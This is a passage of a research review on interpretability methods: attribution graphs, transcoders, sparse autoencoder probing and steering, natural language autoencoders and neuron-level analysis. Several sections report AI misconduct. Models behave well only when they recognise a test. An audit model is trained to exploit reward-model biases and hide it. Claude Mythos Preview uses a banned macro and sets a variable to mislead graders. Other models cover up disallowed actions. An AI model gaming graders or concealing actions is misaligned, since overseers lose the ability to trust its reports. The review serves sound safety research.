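Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents became less active, the latents for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the latents for naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals.

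"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" uses a swap test to check whether Haiku relies on an intermediate representation of Texas when it names the capital of the state containing Dallas. A second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, was used to identify the latents that represented California. Suppressing the Texas latents on the Dallas prompt and activating the California ones made Haiku answer "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer, because Dallas was still in the prompt. Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, though some needed stronger activation, possibly because such places fit less naturally into the circuit.

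The same method showed Haiku planning a rhyme. After a line ending in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" became active on the line break, before the model wrote the next line. Changing these latents altered the final word of that line, but only when the researchers changed them at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

These examples are selected successes. The researchers roughly estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs covered only a small part of what the model was doing.

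Ameisen and colleagues describe several reasons for the failures. The graphs freeze attention patterns, so they don't explain why a head attended where it did, a gap that Kamath and colleagues later addressed. Errors can also hide the mechanism. When someone asked Haiku to write malware in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive latents, even though their inactivity can matter. For example, Haiku's latents for familiar people suppress its latents for being unable to answer. To find this, the researchers had to compare a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

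Other groups have since built their own tools. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list open-source libraries that draw attribution graphs for models including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies the method to Gemma 3 4B using per-layer transcoders.

### The right output from the wrong computation

Unlike an autoencoder, which only describes an activation, a transcoder stands in for a computation, and different computations can produce the same outputs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a model that returns the absolute value of each number in a list. A transcoder can copy this model exactly with two latents per number, one for positive values and one for negative values, and it learned to do so on varied data.

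Olah then repeated one input, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, until it made up about 5% of the data. The transcoder learned a latent that detects this input and produces the whole output. This is sparser, since one latent is active instead of three, but the original model doesn't treat that input specially. A circuit built from this transcoder would show a memorised example that exists only in the transcoder.

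The proposed remedy is to match the original model's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original model, the first output depends only on the first input, but with the memorising latent it also depends on the second and third. Penalising such differences removed the latent almost entirely. But Olah doubts that a real model's Jacobian should be matched perfectly, because superposition adds small dependencies that a clean explanation would leave out.

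Cross-layer transcoders have more room for this kind of error because they can skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) shows this with a hand-built two-layer model that checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The model's first layer makes the two comparisons, and its second layer combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly with no active latents in the second layer. Its first-layer latents had memorised the answers and wrote them directly to the second layer's output. A per-layer transcoder learned both the comparison step and the combination step.

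The scores for attribution graphs can't detect this failure. The transcoder makes no errors, so its replacement score would be perfect.

Lange and colleagues trace the problem to the training loss. Once a latent is active, writing to further layers adds little to the loss. Under the usual penalty, a latent that writes equally strongly to nine layers is penalised only three times (the square root of nine) as much as a latent that writes to one, while nine separate latents would be penalised nine times as much. The loss therefore favours doing as much as possible with early latents.

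Real models show signs of the same thing. On GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had a similar number in each layer. On Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers.

In one case the two kinds of transcoder gave conflicting explanations. Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT software licence's "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph included general latents for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". Suppressing them had a similar effect on a licence the researchers invented. The cross-layer graph had no such latents and made the completion look like pure memorisation.

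The missing step in the toy example matters when someone intervenes on the model. Erasing the two comparisons between the layers breaks the original model, but the cross-layer circuit predicts no change. Readers of the original post objected that the step might not matter, because the transcoder gives the right answer for every possible input. A fairer objection is that the per-layer graph could be the wrong one, since nobody knows the true circuit for the licence, as Lange and colleagues acknowledge. The suppression test makes this less likely because it shows that the verb latents have a real effect.

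Zhuo and colleagues' results suggest that the collapse into early layers is only partial. Their transcoder has a budget of 360 active latents per token, which it can divide freely among the 36 layers. It used 13.8 in layer 3, more than the difficulty of reconstructing that layer would predict, and only 0.9 in the last layer. But it used 12 to 14 in most of the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct.

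One suggested fix is to penalize a latent separately for each layer it writes to. Someone who tried this on Qwen3 replied that it made little difference to how active latents were spread across layers.

### Patching through an unused pathway

Researchers usually check whether a replacement model is faithful by intervening on the original model, but these interventions can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2024 counterexample from Makelov and colleagues, in which patching a direction changes the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

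In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate of an activation is +1 when the prompt is about Paris and −1 when it is about Rome, but no later part of the model uses it. Changing the second coordinate would strongly affect the answer, but it is always zero on real prompts. The model gets its answer from elsewhere.

A researcher patches along the diagonal, the direction halfway between the two coordinates. The Rome activation is (−1, 0) and the Paris activation is (1, 0). Replacing the diagonal component of the Rome activation with that of the Paris activation gives (0, 1). The answer changes because the second coordinate has gone from 0 to 1. The diagonal combines the first coordinate, which carries the information but doesn't affect the answer, with the second, which affects the answer but never carries any information. The patch therefore makes it look as if the model stores the city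 along the diagonal when it doesn't.

Patching each coordinate separately exposes the mistake. The first has no effect, and the second has the same value in both prompts, so patching it changes nothing. This test is harder in a real model, where nobody knows how to divide a latent's direction into such parts. Setting latents to values they never naturally have adds to the risk. Lindsey and colleagues usually did this when they suppressed latents, setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activity. The Dallas result is still hard to explain as an accident, because several swaps gave the specific answers that the graph predicted.

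Ablation can also miss a latent that the model uses if other components compensate for its loss, as backup heads did when the name mover heads were ablated in the indirect object identification circuit.

### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

Transcoders may also improve on neurons less than earlier comparisons suggested. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open per-layer transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and found that many latents each closely copied a single neuron, with similar detection and output directions. These latents were a minority of each dictionary but accounted for about half or more of all latent activity in late layers.

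These neuron copies also accounted for most of the transcoder's similarity to the real MLP. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The neuron copies alone matched that figure, while all the other latents together reached only about 0.05. In dictionaries of about 32,000 latents trained from two random seeds, 7,600 of the 9,800 latents that appeared in both were neuron copies.

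Shabalin and Piotrowski also cite Arora and colleagues (2026), who found that circuits built from neurons were sometimes as sparse and faithful as circuits built from latents. This weakens the earlier finding that the agreement task needs about 1,500 neurons, since the method of estimating effects may have inflated that number.

However, transcoder latents do better than neurons in some comparisons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent was most active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the best neuron almost never was. To translate a Russian word for "red", Gemma used three neurons that each had several meanings, while the transcoder had separate latents for the colour. In addition, the Jacobian measures only the effect of small changes. The results are a good reason to compare any transcoder circuit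 with one made of neurons, but they don't show that the other latents are meaningless.

### Tests for a feature circuit

A circuit can fail because its latents are wrong, because its connections are wrong or because it leaves too much out, and no single test covers all three. Lamsiyah and colleagues count latents that are merely active together as weak evidence for a mechanism, and an intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence also controls for reconstruction error and rules out other routes. In practice, a convincing claim about a feature circuit should pass at least these tests:

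1. **Coverage.** The circuit that people interpreted, rather than a larger one, should reproduce most of the behaviour on new prompts. Its faithfulness should be reported with and without the error nodes.
2. **Specific interventions.** Changing a latent in the original model should alter what the circuit predicts and leave other things alone. The new values should be ones that occur on real prompts, and the edit should keep the reconstruction error in place.
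3. **Intermediate steps.** If the circuit goes from A to B to C, blocking B's input from A should change C. If the circuit goes straight from A to C, erasing what the layers between them compute should not.
4. **Other units.** The main steps should reappear with a new random seed, and with per-layer transcoders or neurons in place of cross-layer latents.

The second test is easy to pass by accident with cross-layer transcoders. Their latents write to many layers, so researchers hold a range of layers fixed while making the change, and direct effects within that range automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes agreement more likely than if they had chosen the range in advance.

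Across many connections, the graph's estimate of one latent's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent in the original model. Perturbations in general had effects one layer later that pointed in a similar direction in the replacement and original models (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the error was already about 40%. The error grew with each further layer, and effect sizes were less accurate with larger dictionaries. A single connection in an attribution graph is therefore fairly reliable, but a chain through many layers needs testing at each step.

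## What the features are used for and how they compare with simpler methods

Many people who use a dictionary want to detect a concept, change a model's behaviour, or find out why a model did something odd, and they don't need a whole circuit for that. Simpler methods exist for each of these jobs, and they usually do at least as well when the researcher already knows which concept matters. The best reason to use a dictionary is therefore to find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

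### Detecting a known concept

The usual way to detect a concept is to collect texts with and without it and train a linear probe on the model's activations. The probe computes a score, $w \cdot x + b$, for each activation $x$ and classifies the concept as present when the score is positive. Sparse probing instead trains the classifier on a few SAE latents.

The encoder computes the latents from $x$, so they can't contain information that $x$ lacks. They can only help a probe by putting that information in a more usable form. A probe on thousands of raw coordinates can fit accidental patterns in a small training set. A probe on one latent that already tracks the concept is less prone to this because it has far fewer weights to fit. Latents should therefore help most when labels are scarce or unreliable.

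Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes on autoencoder latents under four difficult conditions: few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test texts that differ from the training texts. The latent probes beat ordinary classifiers on some datasets, but this is weak evidence because, across more than a hundred datasets, almost any extra method will win a few times by chance. A fairer test compares a researcher who can choose among ordinary classifiers with one who can also choose latent probes. Kantamneni and colleagues could not design a combination of methods including latent probes that consistently beat a combination of ordinary classifiers alone.

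They also tried using latents to find spurious correlations, to spot badly made datasets, and to build probes that read many tokens at once. Each use looked promising until the researchers found a simple baseline that did about as well. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say this pattern misled them repeatedly and that they had wanted the autoencoders to win. The same caution applies to SHIFT, which used latents to stop a classifier from relying on gender, because deleting gendered words from the biographies also does well on that task.

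Some published results are more favourable. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a study by Gallifant and colleagues in which classifiers built on Gemma's latents beat baselines that used the model's activation at the last token. A classifier that pools latents over a text can use information from every token, whereas these baselines use only the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues also let the ordinary probe learn to pool over tokens, much of the apparent advantage of pooled latents disappeared. This probably explains part of the disagreement, but not all of it, because both studies looked at pooling.

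Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, ran a test closer to practical monitoring. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. They then tested the probes on kinds of jailbreaks that were not in the training data. A probe on a few readable latents did worse than an ordinary linear probe, which was nearly perfect. The researchers had expected the probe on latents to generalise better, because it would have less opportunity to learn quirks of the training set.

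The baseline was nearly perfect, so this test could not have shown a large benefit from latents, but it did show that they performed worse. Absorption is one likely reason, since it would make a "harmful request" latent miss some harmful requests. For monitoring a concept with plenty of labelled examples, the linear probe is the better starting point, and it also takes less compute.

### Steering towards a known concept

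To steer with a latent, researchers add its direction to the activation while the model runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The main alternative replaces $d_i$ with a difference of means,

$$v = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{concept present}] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{concept absent}]$$

which needs two sets of texts and no training. Prompting is simpler still. Someone who wants a model to write about bridges can ask it to.

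Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with prompting, fine-tuning and simpler methods in *AxBench*, a benchmark for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Prompting steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning. Simple methods such as the difference of means were best at detecting concepts. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

A later benchmark of language control found a similar gap. The goal was to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language, and the score combined using the right language with giving a relevant answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that a plain difference of means scored 84.5 at layer 20, while a difference of means in the autoencoder's latents scored 42.3 at layer 25. The gap can't be attributed entirely to the autoencoder, because layer 25 may be a worse place to change the language. The comparison is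 fair for the two methods as a whole, but measuring how much harm the latents themselves do would require running both methods at the same layer.

The simpler method also did at least as well as sparse autoencoders in testing a model before its release. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for "this is an evaluation" from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better, although researchers had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders partly because they hoped to find cleaner directions.

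Latents do sometimes steer well. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that, when few labelled examples were available, ablating latents was more effective than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed example in *Circuits Updates*. They gave 129 two-option multiple-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

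The researchers traced the drop in accuracy to attention. Harm-detection latents on the key side interacted with a refusal latent on the query side, which lowered certain heads' attention to the right answer. To test this explanation, they steered against that one refusal latent, and accuracy recovered to 93%. Steering with a plain refusal direction might have restored accuracy just as well, but it would not have led them to the interaction between the harm and refusal latents.

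### Finding a concept nobody named

In nearly all of these comparisons, researchers had named the concept in advance and could collect examples of it. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues against using a dictionary for such concepts. Nanda and colleagues reached the same view after spending much of 2024 on autoencoders. They consider autoencoders a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but think a researcher with a clear target is better off building a dataset for it.

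A probe or a difference of means needs labelled examples, so researchers can only use it to find concepts they have already thought to look for. A dictionary needs no labels and provides thousands of candidate features, which researchers can rank by, for example, how much more active each became after fine-tuning. A candidate's description only has to be good enough to suggest an experiment. False negatives from absorption do little harm in this kind of search, although they make a feature useless as a monitor.

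The role of "and" in the indirect object circuit is a small example of what autoencoders can uncover. Researchers had studied that circuit closely for over a year without suspecting that "and" played a role. Nanda and colleagues also credit autoencoders with the discovery that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and with evidence that models plan ahead.

OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment is a larger example. Other researchers had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it behave badly on unrelated questions, but nobody knew why. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the activity of latents before and after fine-tuning and found several for "misaligned personas". One for a toxic persona had the strongest control over the behaviour, and its activity helped predict which models would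 become misaligned.

A researcher who already suspected a toxic persona could have collected toxic dialogue and computed a difference of means. The dictionary's contribution was a way to find that hypothesis, so a fair baseline for this result would be another way of generating hypotheses, such as asking the fine-tuned model about itself or reading many of its answers.

### An audit with a hidden objective

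Discovery is hard to score because nobody knows the right answer in advance. One solution is to train a model with a known secret and test whether people or AI agents can find it without being told. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in 2025 with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked.

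The researchers first trained the model on documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers in training. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of telling people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this. To succeed, an auditor must go beyond noticing individual behaviors, such as chocolate in every recipe, and find their root cause, which is that the model exploits the reward-model biases it learned about in training.

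Human teams succeeded at this, in part with sparse autoencoders, and the result became a leading example of what researchers can discover with dictionaries. Two later findings make it less impressive. Plain semantic search of the training data, which finds passages by meaning, also worked well. And when Bricken and colleagues gave the job to AI agents, the agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents but failed with one trained on data without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the autoencoder may have worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents.

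The argument for using sparse autoencoders for discovery is limited, because their dictionaries tend to miss concepts that are rare in the text they were trained on. A secret objective that a model picked up by accident would often be rare in that text.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder also compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but passes it through a written description instead of a list of latents. It has two parts, both made from copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser reads an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises

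$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train it as follows:

1. They have another model summarise snippets of text, and train the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse. Without this start, the verbaliser writes nonsense. After it, the pair typically explains 30% to 40% of the variance.
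2. For each activation, the verbaliser writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor turns each one back into an activation.
3. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions with a low reconstruction error more likely. Ordinary gradient descent can't train the verbaliser because the gradient can't pass through sampled text.
4. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression.

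The finished versions explained 60% to 80% of the variance. A description can give a low reconstruction error without being true or even readable, so the two parts could in principle have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes reduced the variance explained only slightly, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

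The descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and statements that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. These false claims are a serious problem because a reader can check claims about the text against the text, but has no similar way to check claims about what the model is representing.

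The other drawback is the amount of compute required. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means writing about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical at roughly that scale. An autoencoder's encoder needs one matrix multiplication per token. Training also takes substantial compute: the reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs.

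### What the descriptions found

The strongest case for the method comes from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript that ended in a Russian answer, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected a fault in the training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. Researchers would not have thought to build a probe for whether the model represented the user as secretly Russian.

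In a second case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a rigged calculator that returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph built from latents provided a separate, more mechanical check and supported this hypothesis. A latent for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed a latent for numbers ending in 92 on the tool's output.

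A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, used a macro in a task that prohibited macros and put a variable called "No_macro_used=True" in its script. During the model's audit, the descriptions presented this variable as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, which suggested that the model had reasoned about grading without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured how often Opus 4.6 represents that it is being tested without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. They flagged 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding sessions.

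Because one hit in 50 descriptions is enough to flag a transcript, rare mistakes can inflate the percentages. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged ($1 - 0.999^{50}$). The percentages are therefore only useful for comparing sets of transcripts. Two experiments support this use. Steering the model towards or away from a representation of being tested moved the measure in the expected direction, and rewriting prompts to be more realistic never raised it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a linear probe might also work for such comparisons.

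They then repeated the audit of the model with the hidden objective, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. This time they trained both the sparse autoencoder and the natural language autoencoder on general data without the invented documents.

| Training data the auditor could search | Adding a sparse autoencoder | Adding a natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable help | The auditor could find the root cause |
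| Pretraining data only | No reliable help | No benefit, since search alone did well |
| All training data | No reliable help | Success became more frequent |

The sparse autoencoder had latents for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. The descriptions sometimes labelled a behaviour as a known reward model bias, and occasionally named the Oxford study, but they didn't help the auditor find significantly more of the individual biases.

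The comparison gives the new method an advantage because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already contain what that model learned from the invented documents, while the sparse autoencoder starts without that knowledge. The advantage is legitimate, since auditors of a real model could also copy it, but it is unclear how much of a description comes from the activation and how much from the verbaliser's weights. The result also depends on the layer. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders trained at a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

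Even so, this is the most direct test of discovery so far, and the dictionary did worse. A sparse autoencoder is still more transparent than a verbaliser. Its output is a simple function of the activation, and a researcher can see which direction produced it, whereas nobody can say which part of an activation led a verbaliser to write a particular sentence.

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, turns activations into words using less compute. It averages, over many texts, how changes in a layer's activations affect what comes later in the model, and uses the resulting matrix to translate an activation into a list of vocabulary tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping activations into clusters and in effect discarding the clusters that gave poor results. The new version was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's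 reasoning. It still uses one linear map per layer, so it takes little compute to run, but it can only express concepts that a single token can express.

### Neurons without a dictionary

All these methods are based on the assumption that a model's own neurons are too hard to interpret. In the autumn of 2026, Goodfire, which had earlier released autoencoders for Llama models, published Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which disputes that assumption. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and that most neurons in modern models are understandable as they are.

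Part of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had almost no readable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. Cammarata found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network has several for different types. On the superposition account, a smaller network should instead pack more unrelated things into each neuron.

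Cammarata gives preliminary estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these two poles separately. About 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

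Cammarata attributes neurons that seem to mix meanings to "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then comes to detect related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might well call it polysemantic. But the explanation is hard to test, because a chain of associations can connect almost any two things. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and says the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

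In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token uses only some of the MLP neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest.

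AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron under study and wrote a description of it. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

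These results are strong enough to make neurons a serious baseline, but some of the figures are less impressive than they look. In a layer that computes 4,000 neurons per token, keeping 7.8% of activations would still leave 312 to read, compared with an L0 of 30 to 60 for a typical public dictionary. The 95% figure has the same weakness as most labelling scores, because random text is an easy comparison and false alarms add up when a neuron is rarely active. The simulation results apply to strong activations, where descriptions work best.

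Tigges and colleagues also compare neurons with random directions. This is the right control for the claim that neurons are special, since a good pipeline can find patterns in almost any direction, but it can't show whether neurons are better than latents. Testing that would require the same agents to describe neurons, transcoder latents and random directions, and the same judge to score the descriptions on texts chosen to be confusingly similar.

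Other evidence is mixed. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder latents copy single neurons, which supports Goodfire's view, but they also found neurons in Gemma with several meanings for which the transcoder had separate latents. Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic still took it as established in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026) that neurons are polysemantic and that dictionaries help to separate their meanings. They add that even a perfect set of units would have misleading weights between components that never interact in practice, as Ameisen and colleagues had seen with transcoder latents.

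The neuron work has attracted commercial interest and some dispute. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. If the results hold up, the case for dictionaries would weaken most in MLP circuits. Neurons don't directly help with attention outputs or the residual stream, which have no such natural units.

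### Why the laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's team stopped prioritizing basic autoencoder research in early 2025, after its results on harmful intent. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that the team would also no longer aim to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would judge its work by "proxy tasks", measurable problems on current models that stand in for problems expected with future ones.

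The team gives several reasons. Dictionaries still had large reconstruction errors, with no sign that these would go away. When one component fails, others often compensate, so ablation results are hard to interpret. Most existing techniques also work poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, that of large models acting as agents over long chains of reasoning. The team also felt that it had measured the wrong thing. It had spent months improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction without finding out whether autoencoders were useful, and it learned more from a few tests on practical tasks.

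The last part of this argument is the strongest because it rests on the team's own record. The conclusion that other researchers should do the same is weaker. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique published on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that interpretability methods have overhead that black-box methods don't, so judging both by the same tasks will favour whatever raises the score and discard work that produces understanding. It also criticises natural language autoencoders because they can invent the thoughts they are supposed to reveal and can't show where a description came from. Nanda and colleagues anticipated the objection about tasks, arguing that a proxy task can itself test understanding, as the hidden-objective audit does.

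Anthropic, which had done more than any other company to develop dictionaries, changed its priorities a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team had long aimed to break models into interpretable parts and describe how the parts interact. The team now puts more effort into work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons have more to do with what newer models do than with the failure of any benchmark. Some have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems or tried to cover up actions that were not allowed, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time. A model's written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. A complete account of a model's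 mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text has gone well enough that Anthropic bases production monitors on such tools. Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic still use dictionaries, but as one tool among several and no longer as the expected route to a full explanation. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in 2025, after lowering the priority of basic research on the method, and Nanda and colleagues still list autoencoders among the tools for working out why a model behaved as it did. At Anthropic, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) reported in the June *Circuits Updates* on turn-averaged sparse autoencoders, which apply the method to whole turns of a conversation. Anthropic's attribution graphs also still use latents as their units.

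### Matching the question to the tool

Nanda and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and using more complex methods only when those fail. The table applies that advice to the questions in this field.

| Question | Start with | When a dictionary is worth adding |
|---|---|---|
| Is a known concept present? | A linear probe on labelled activations | Rarely, unless examples are too scarce to train a probe |
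| How can I increase or reduce a known behaviour? | Prompting, then a difference of means | When the aim is to test an explanation, or there are few examples |
| Why did the model do something unexpected? | Variations of the prompt, and a search of the training data if available | To rank candidate causes, alongside natural language descriptions of selected tokens |
| What did fine-tuning change? | Reading outputs from before and after | To find latents whose activity changed most |
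| Is a natural language description accurate? | Recurrence over neighbouring tokens, and changes to the prompt | To check it with latents or an attribution graph |
| Which parts of the model matter for a task? | Activation patching on heads and layers | When whole heads or layers do too many things at once |
| How do the MLP layers compute an answer? | A circuit of neurons | When the neurons have several meanings and transcoder latents separate them |
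| Why did a head attend to a token? | Contrastive covariances, if the property is known | When nobody knows which property the head matches on |
| Is anything suspicious happening across millions of tokens? | Cheap linear probes | For concepts without labelled data, allowing for missed cases |
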